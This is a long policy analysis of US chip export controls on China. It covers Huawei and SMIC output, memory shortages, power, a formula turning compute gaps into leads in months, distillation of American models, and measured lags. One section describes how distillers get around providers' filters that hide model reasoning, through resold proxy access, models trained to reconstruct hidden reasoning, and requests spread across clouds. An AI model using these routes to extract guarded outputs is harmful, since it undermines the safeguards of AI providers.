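Some Chinese companies still expect to suffer. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and delay updates. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed, because they have no other business to fund them through a long delay. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might rent chips for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because a week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down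 as chief executive during a scandal over espionage and diverted chips. Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which may make smuggling harder.

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

In the long run, China can escape these restrictions only by making enough good chips itself, and it started out making almost none. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware.

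Huawei's best AI chip this year, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of it between the H100 and the H200, but reports in the same article that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, which is less than half the speed of an H100. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by next year.

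Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. McGuire expected the Ascend 960, the first Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200, in the last quarter of 2027, but according to ServerNews, Huawei now promises a version for training in the first quarter of that year.

Huawei's software further reduces the performance of its chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

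Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for the processors. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print each fine pattern in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and risks more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030.

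Yield, the share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer at D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has no defects with a probability of about e^(−D×A). Huawei's previous flagship used two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 4. If D is 0.2, 26 percent of the larger pieces would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones. This probably explains why Huawei shrank them, even though a smaller piece has less computing power.

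SMIC may nonetheless be able to make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else, and thinks its own forecasts for SMIC's yields are conservative. The Hindustan Times, however, describes SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

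Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 production use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Half use slower memory of a kind common in phones and laptops. About 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory from a stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in more recently.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started to produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works. Epoch AI's model has CXMT increasing its monthly production of wafers for this memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's computing per gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times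 Huawei's to nine times.

The forecasts below give Huawei's yearly output of AI compute as a share of Nvidia's, except IFP's, which compares it with total American output. IFP's figure comes from testimony in favour of controls, published by the Hudson Institute.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | Under 3% | 1% | – |
| McGuire, high case | 4% | 2% | – |
| IFP, in Hudson Institute testimony | 1–2% | – | – |
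| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 0.5% | – | About 1% |

Huawei has done better than McGuire's middle case. Epoch AI now thinks it made 800,000 chips in 2025, a figure McGuire treated as an extreme assumption and which was twice the highest public estimate at the time. But Nvidia's output is so much larger that this hardly changes the ratio between the two companies.

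Smuggled memory wouldn't narrow the gap much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

### After 2028

Chinese memory production could grow much faster towards the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China produces 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, or 6 to 9 percent of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia doubled its production between those years.

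Nvidia's output will probably keep growing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. To catch up, China's output has to grow faster than that for several years. In the optimistic scenario, Huawei's output would exceed that growth rate between 2028 and 2030, but not before.

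Lithography will probably take China longer to master. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists lithography and memory among the hardest bottlenecks for Chinese chipmaking. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing an extreme ultraviolet machine and hoped for volume production by 2027, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready before 2030. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict and the controls cover more equipment and components.

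Huawei has two ways to increase computing power without printing finer circuits. It plans to stack layers of circuitry, which fits in more transistors, but the first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked chips. Huawei also connects more chips in each system. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 and its new SuperPoD joins 8,192.

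In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's SuperPoD connects thousands of chips, too many for this, so distant ones share slower connections. It works well if software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, as it might for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. But larger systems need more switches and optical links, so they use more power and break down more often. Connecting chips also doesn't make up for a shortage of them. McGuire calculated that even in his high case Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks.

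### Can electricity make up for chips?

China can best compensate for inefficient chips with plentiful electricity. McGuire, who thinks the controls are working, accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls energy "China's Expanding Edge". *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that a campus that opened in Inner Mongolia in August has a planned capacity of two gigawatts. American companies often wait years for permits and grid connections.

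But China's surplus electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if it has enough chips, and the surplus doesn't increase their number. Suppose every AI chip, with its cooling and networking, needs two kilowatts. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would then need three gigawatts, and Nvidia's 5.9 million about twelve. Huawei's chips would use more than six times as much power per unit of computing as Nvidia's, but one and a half campuses like the one in Inner Mongolia could run them all.

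The power shortage matters more on the American side. If American companies and their allies could power only half of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain about 13 times as much compute from it as China would from Huawei's, instead of 26 times. China would still be far behind. American companies can also put chips in countries with spare electricity, although they then depend on the host government. According to CNAS, they still want more chips than they can buy, so power is not yet their only constraint.

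China's electricity surplus could become decisive if China solves its memory problem and the American grid stays congested. China could then use each additional chip immediately, while some American chips waited for a grid connection. Until then, the surplus mainly keeps China from having a power shortage on top of its chip shortage.

### Do the controls slow China or help Huawei?

Critics of the controls say that Washington has given Huawei a market by cutting off Nvidia's Chinese customers. Huawei had a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, twice its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Nvidia, which would profit from looser controls, told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed from competing" for Chinese data centres.

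Domestic market share is weak evidence for this view because it rises when the foreign supplier leaves. Suppose China gets a million new AI chips one year, 40 percent of them domestic, and half a million the next, 90 percent of them domestic. The domestic share more than doubles, but Chinese factories make only 50,000 more chips and the country gets half as many new chips overall. UBS's forecast is also compatible with IFP's expectation that American-designed chips will provide about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027, because UBS looks at new supply while IFP includes older and rented chips.

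A better argument for the critics is that Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can then fix them and design its next chips around what the labs need. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI, which is otherwise pessimistic about Huawei, thinks this process could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though the process has barely begun.

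McGuire argues that Huawei's falling share of global production shows the controls are working, and that selling H200s would remove China's most serious constraint. He notes that DeepSeek again named compute as its main limitation in December 2025. But Huawei's share also depends on how much Nvidia produces, so it can fall even while Huawei's own production grows quickly.

Both sides may be right about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips to China sends buyers to Huawei, while bans on selling lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Washington could therefore slow China's supply with equipment controls even if its chip controls strengthen Huawei. Banning chips while allowing equipment sales would probably be the worst combination for the United States in the long run.

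Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that its drive for self-sufficiency would continue without the bans. McGuire had interpreted Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but when Washington approved the H200, Beijing restricted that too, with exceptions for a few companies. CEIAS notes that China had also been investing heavily in its own chip industry for years before the 2022 controls. If Washington ended its chip controls, Beijing might limit imports to what its companies need until Huawei can replace them. That would give China more compute now while protecting its domestic industry.

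The next two years should provide better evidence. If the critics are right, Chinese output measured in H100-equivalents should grow faster than Epoch AI predicts, and labs that have adapted to Huawei's chips should keep buying them even when they can get Nvidia's. If the defenders are right, CXMT's yields should stay low, and labs should go back to Nvidia whenever Beijing or Washington lets them. A release of the H200s in Hong Kong would help show which chips the labs prefer.

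The United States may not keep its policy steady long enough to show how fast China could close the compute gap. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement of controls with trading them away in deals with China, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

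## How a compute gap becomes a lead measured in months

The third premise is that a compute gap produces a capability lead, meaning that the follower takes some months to match the leader's best model. The length of the lead depends on the size of the gap and how quickly the follower's compute grows.

Suppose bloc A can put R times as much compute into its best model as bloc B, and each bloc multiplies its compute by g every year. B reaches A's present amount after t years, when its growth has made up the whole gap and g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives the compute delay:

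t = ln R / ln g

If the leader has ten times as much compute as its rival, and the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, the rival will reach the leader's current level in ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

B can match A's present model sooner than that, because better methods keep reducing the compute it needs. Suppose both blocs learn the same methods at the same time, and those methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of m each year. Effective compute then grows by g × m, and the capability lead is

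t = ln R / ln(g × m)

With m = 3, in line with the older estimates of algorithmic progress, the lead is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. In that time B's compute grows 3.9-fold and better methods make it 2.5 times as effective, which together give B the tenfold increase it needs to match A's starting position. A's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so B's new model is still ten months behind A's newest.

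The lead grows with the logarithm of the gap, so even large changes in the gap move the lead only a little. At these growth rates, each doubling of the gap adds about three months, and A would need a hundredfold gap to be 20 months ahead. Halving A's training compute would shorten its lead by only three months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this reasoning to argue that American labs could accept limits on their compute and probably still stay ahead.

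This is only a rule of thumb. It leaves out differences in growth between the blocs, methods that one side keeps secret, and anything B learns directly from A's models.

### What a month is worth

Slower progress gives A a longer lead in months. The table shows the lead from the same tenfold gap at different speeds.

| Compute growth per year | Gain from methods per year | A's lead | Effective compute gained in one month |
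|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 times | 6 months | 47% |
| 5 times | 3 times | 10 months | 25% |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 14 months | 18% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 25 months | 10% |

In every row A has ten times B's effective compute, so A's model is ahead of B's by the same amount whether the lead is six months or 25. The 25-month lead is longer only because progress is slower. The extra months do help A with work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as repairing software or training soldiers.

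This makes it hard to say how many months are enough, because a target in months would have to change whenever the speed of progress did. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could then regulate. She asked them "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer.

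### Access for followers, performance for leaders

Better methods help B catch up with A's old models, but they also help A build new ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance from the same investment.

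In their illustration, three developers have different amounts to invest in compute. The largest investor is the first to train a model with capability X. Further gains in efficiency later let the second developer, which has a moderate budget, reach X too, but by then the largest investor can train a substantially better model.

Suppose that X initially takes 10²⁶ operations, A can run exactly that many, and B can run 10²⁵. If neither compute budget grows and methods improve threefold a year, B gets X after about 25 months. By then, A can use its budget to do what would have taken 10²⁷ operations at the start.

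Whether B has caught up depends on what X is. If X is the ability to find serious flaws in common software, B can now attack any system that A hasn't repaired, even though A's model is better. A's lead still helped, because A learned of the danger first and had 25 months to prepare for it. But if A and B are competing to sell the best model, B gains much less from reaching a level that A passed two years earlier.

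### From sixteenfold to thirteen months

ChinaTalk considers an IFP estimate the best work so far on how long the American lead would be if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models. IFP estimated that the leading American labs have about sixteen times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. It then used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert that ratio into a lead of about 13 months. According to Heffernan, IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model. From experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1, IFP estimated that Chinese labs can recover about 6.5 months of the lead through distillation.

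The rule of thumb gives nearly the same lead as IFP's 13 months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a sixteenfold gap is worth 12.3 months, and growth of about thirteenfold would make it 13. Because 4 × 4 = 16, a fourfold gap is worth half as many months as a sixteenfold one, which is why 80,000 Hours can say that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

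The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that researchers measure, but this does not confirm the estimate, because a smaller compute gap and less effective distillation would produce the same lag. If the true ratio is eight, at the upper end of the more plausible range for total compute, IFP's conversion gives a lead of just under ten months, and distillation would have to shorten it by only about three. The ratio can also be smaller when single labs are compared. AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A ratio between five and ten would give a lead of seven to ten months before accounting for distillation.

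ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lag because researchers date models by their public release, and American labs often use their best models internally for months beforehand. It also argues that China gains more than the estimated 6.5 months from American work, since distillation is only one way to learn from a leader. It calls this broader learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else.

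Besides tighter chip controls, IFP wants government help against distillation, and its estimate makes both measures look worthwhile.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation reduces the compute B needs to find out how to solve hard problems. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American labs now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, often many times, and training strengthens the approaches that work. B can skip much of this trial and error by training its own model on solutions from A's model.

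CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses of a stronger model. B can use it to invent training tasks, remove errors and duplicates from data B already owns, or grade attempts by B's own model during reinforcement learning. Although almost any model can check a sum, only a very capable one can judge whether a large program rewritten in another language has kept all its features working.

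Chinese labs do this on a large scale, if American companies are right about who is behind the accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In a later report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. CNAS says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

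How much distillation helps depends on the test. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent after training on R1's outputs, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Distillation reduced the compute needed by several orders of magnitude on one mathematics test, but only several-fold on a test of graduate-level science, so Epoch AI distrusts results from any single test. It tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. By the rule of thumb, a threefold saving would be worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight, and IFP's figure falls within that range.

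Measuring distillation's effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding and science skills are easier to copy through distillation, or because Chinese labs chose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

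CNAS argues that capable companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to make the mistake of using distillation if it didn't pay off. This is good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost, but little evidence of how large the benefit is, because querying a model costs much less than training one. Chan thinks distillation improves models only somewhat and doesn't fully explain China's progress, and he points to Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as original work. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

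Even the highest estimates are about catching up with the leader, not overtaking it. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. To pass the leader, the follower would need better methods of its own or more compute.

### Hiding the reasoning

American labs have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation. The company says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though they might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent.

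Cutting distillers' data by 90 percent could reduce what they learn by much less than 90 percent. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A tenth of that would still be more than twice the amount needed to distil R1, though a hundredth would be too little. Matching a newer and broader model takes far more data, so the defences may matter more at today's frontier than R1 suggests.

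Chinese labs also have ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. Hiding the reasoning protects coding skills the least, because a customer who asks Claude to repair a program has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that sequence. In Anthropic's first disclosure, MiniMax's campaign accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and focused on this kind of coding.

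No single company can see all the traffic. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. CNAS points out that this promise may prevent Anthropic from noticing a campaign there. If a lab spreads its requests over several clouds, each provider sees only a fragment of them.

### Other ways the lead shrinks or grows

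B can also copy A's methods from published papers and former employees, without using A's models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. But Epoch AI observes that even a lab that learned a method on the day of a release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. A also learns from B, especially when B publishes its work.

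Waiting also makes some inputs cheaper. Leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. The companies that make these often sell them more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. A follower can then buy the same training material and spend the savings on chips.

If A publishes a model's weights, or B steals them, A's lead on that model falls to zero. A's next model restores part of the lead, and if B can't steal again, the lead should return towards the length that the compute gap supports. But B would still have a better starting point for its own training. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation gets around those defences because it uses only a model's answers. Once one Chinese lab distils Claude's skills into a model and publishes the weights, its domestic rivals can distil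 that model freely.

A's most direct way to lengthen its lead is to keep its best models private. ChinaTalk suggests that if American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. The true lead could then grow even while comparisons of public models showed it shrinking. Keeping methods secret has a similar effect. If A's methods are a year ahead of B's, and methods improve threefold a year, A has a threefold advantage in addition to its advantage in chips, which adds about five months to its lead. Epoch AI adds that once AI does more of the research, the lead could grow even if the compute gap stays constant.

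Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 12-month lead takes a fifteenfold gap and a 24-month lead takes a 225-fold gap. The roughly elevenfold gap that Anthropic cites would give a lead of less than 11 months, even if distillation stopped entirely. IFP's figure of 13 months would fall just inside the range. Anthropic also expects "a period of great acceleration in AI capabilities". If both sides progressed faster, a given compute gap would produce a shorter lead, so a two-year lead would require the acceleration to benefit mainly the United States.

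### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure a lag by taking a Chinese model's score, finding when an American model first reached it, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores don't overlap, so the American model was very probably better.

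Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight Chinese models with closed ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported on the study in July 2026. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the British and American governments had also tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyber operations. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collected several newer figures, including one from the software organisation Mozilla.

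| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV, for most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| US–UK assessment, in CFR, 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, cyber skills | About 6 months |
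| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures agree well, given how different the tests are. They are much lower than the 17-month compute delay in the worked example and somewhat lower than its ten-month capability lead.

Other comparisons make the two countries look almost equal. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). That number comes from Chatbot Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. The percentage means little, because adding a thousand points to every rating would shrink it without changing which answers people prefer. If these ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56 percent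 of the time. Epoch AI reports that users preferred GPT-5 to its smaller and cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, by the same margin. Models that users rate almost equally in ordinary conversation can therefore differ greatly on harder work.

Developers' own tests also make their models look good. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests when it released the model in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 19 tests on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The joint government assessment was less favourable to K3, but it covered only cyber skills.

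### The delays of November 2026

Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs now face both defences against distillation and a shortage of rented chips. It gives no method for that number, so the number is better treated as a forecast than a measurement. It also notes that Anthropic's latest public model scored 65 on a widely used index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The index had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so these scores are hard to compare with earlier ones.

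Reports of late releases support the same conclusion. Lin cites a Reuters report from 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the new American rule on remote access could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was then a week old and existing data centres had until February to comply, so it probably doesn't explain the whole delay, unless operators had already begun to turn Chinese customers away. Chan expects the defences against distillation to slow smaller updates first, because these updates rely on the late stages of training. Restrictions on rented chips should matter more for flagship models, which begin with a very large training run.

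A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute. Longer intervals would increase its average lag. Suppose a Chinese lab's new model is four months behind on the day it comes out, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With six months between releases, the lag rises from four months to ten and averages seven. With twelve months between them, it rises from four to sixteen and averages ten. Other labs' releases would fill in some of the wait, but a lab short of compute would probably also start further behind each time. Because the lag grows between releases, it looks shorter when measured just after a Chinese release than just before the next one.

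### Equal models, unequal numbers

Even if B caught up completely, Lennart Heim, one of the three researchers who described the access and performance effects, thinks A would still have the more important advantage. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year and told policymakers not to overreact if it did. The prediction turned out to be premature.

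Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a single product as good as that of a competitor with ten, but the competitor can make far more of it and try out new products at the same time. Training one model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China can keep a few models competitive by concentrating on them, but this leaves much less compute for running them.

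He asks readers to think of AI systems as remote employees whose number depends on the chips available. Suppose A and B have the same model, each running copy needs one H100-equivalent, and each bloc uses half its chips to run copies. A, with ten million chips, gets five million workers, and B, with one million, gets 500,000. B can get the model through distillation, a download or theft, but it would still lack the chips to run the other 4.5 million workers. B could run several times as many copies by distilling its model into a smaller one, but A could do the same.

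B can still match A wherever it chooses to concentrate. If A assigns 100,000 copies to finding flaws in military software, B can do the same and have 400,000 left for everything else. Extra copies are also worth less once a task has enough of them, since a flaw that one copy has found doesn't need to be found again. The advantage Heim describes is therefore largest in work that can use millions of copies, such as running services across an economy or testing many research ideas at once. It is smallest in a narrow task where one capable model is enough.

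## Which leads last while both sides' compute grows

A constant compute gap keeps bloc A a constant number of months ahead, but this gives A a permanent lead in ability only if there is always more ability to gain. Suppose B is ten months behind. While A's model is improving from doing half of some set of tasks to doing most of them, that delay leaves B much worse off. Once A's model can do 99.9 percent of the tasks, it has almost no room to improve on them, so ten months later B's model is nearly as good.

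*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) works this out for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. It compares a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on training a model, with a frontier developer, which starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the frontier developer's about fourteenfold.

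The gap in loss widens at first and then shrinks, because both models approach the floor that no amount of training removes. If α is the exponent in the scaling law, the gap peaks after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (α × ln 3.6)

With α = 0.155, the frontier developer's advantage in loss peaks after about 3.3 years. By then it is using about 70 times as much compute. Its advantage in loss then shrinks even though its advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of α, the peak comes after about ten years.

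### Meek and mighty measures

Few people care about loss for its own sake. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that shares three authors with the earlier one, asked which other measures behave in the same way. They write P(C) for the performance a model reaches with effective compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. Two developers start with compute C₀. One multiplies it by b every year and the other by a smaller factor a, with both factors above 1. The measure is meek if, for every such a, b and C₀,

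P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A performance measure is "mighty" if the gap between the two developers does not close as their compute grows. Closing the gap is a demanding test, because the ratio of their compute grows without limit. On a mighty measure, the gap may grow or settle at a constant size.

Their first result is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. The slower developer's compute also grows without limit, so both developers climb towards the same ceiling. Suppose a model's score is C/(C + 100), and A always has ten times as much compute as B:

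| A's compute | B's compute | A's score | B's score | Gap in score | Gap in log₁₀ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 9% | 41 points | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 8 points | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.09 points | 1 |

The scores eventually converge even if A's lead in compute grows. If A's compute grows a hundredfold at each step and B's grows tenfold, A goes from having 10 times B's compute to having 10,000 times as much, while the gap in score goes from 41 points to 49, then 9, then 1.

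### Why log log C is the boundary

An unbounded measure can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that it is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C → 0.

Suppose B has 10ᵗ units of compute after t years and A has 10²ᵗ. Measured by log C, where C is a side's compute, A has 2t and B has t, so A's lead keeps growing. Measured by log log C, A's lead stays constant, because log 2t − log t = log 2. On any measure that grows more slowly, such as the square root of log log C, the lead shrinks toward zero.

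The proof's one regularity condition is that the rate at which P rises with log log C must eventually move in only one direction. This rules out measures that rise in steps spaced further and further apart. Such a measure could grow very slowly on average, yet A would be a full step ahead whenever it had reached a new step and B had not.

For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, log log C (in base 10) is about 1.4. Raising it by one would take 10²⁶⁰ operations, which nobody will ever perform. The practical question is therefore whether a measure has a ceiling.

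The boundary is this low because the theorem allows the compute gap to grow exponentially. If one side instead keeps ten times the other's compute, the same reasoning puts the boundary at log C. The two sides then stay a constant distance apart on a measure that grows in proportion to log C, and converge on one that grows more slowly.

### One ability, two measures

Two models' scores can converge while the ratio between their failure rates grows. In the last row of the table, A's model fails at 0.01 percent of tasks and B's at 0.1 percent. Engineers would say that A's model has four nines of reliability (99.99 percent) and B's has three (99.9 percent). Across the three rows, A's advantage grows from about a quarter of a nine to one nine, while its advantage in score almost disappears. Someone who checks every answer would hardly notice the difference, but a company that runs a million unsupervised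 tasks a day would have 100 failures with A's model and 1,000 with B's.

Real models probably gain reliability much more slowly than in this example. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, if A had ten times as much compute as B, it would make about 30 percent fewer errors, so its lead on this important measure could be permanent but modest.

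The length of task a model can complete also has no upper limit. If each step fails with probability ε, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the share of correct steps by less than one percentage point, but lengthens the task the model has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693. Better models therefore keep benefiting a programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project, but add less and less for one who checks the AI's work every few hours.

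The shrinking American lead over China on MMLU, which Abiri cited, is compatible with a widening compute gap because the test has a maximum score. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests has no maximum and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On a scale like that, Chinese models can stay several months behind indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap could shrink on one measure while growing on a similar one.

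### Abilities with a threshold

Some abilities matter mainly once a model reaches a certain threshold. A state that wants to find a particular flaw in a program, or design a particular weapon, gains little from a model that is far better than the job requires. For these abilities, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay a rival. As long as B's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, B will eventually cross the threshold, and the lead formula can be used to estimate roughly how long that takes.

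The United States faced this problem with an earlier generation of computers. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* explains that US export controls in the 1990s relied on the premise that some national security problems could be solved only very badly, or not at all, without high-performance machines. But *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, found that the government could not effectively control some of these computers. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1998 that the study expected controls on machines below 7,000 million theoretical operations a second to become "increasingly ineffectual". A single H100 chip now performs more than 50,000 times as many operations a second, though at lower precision.

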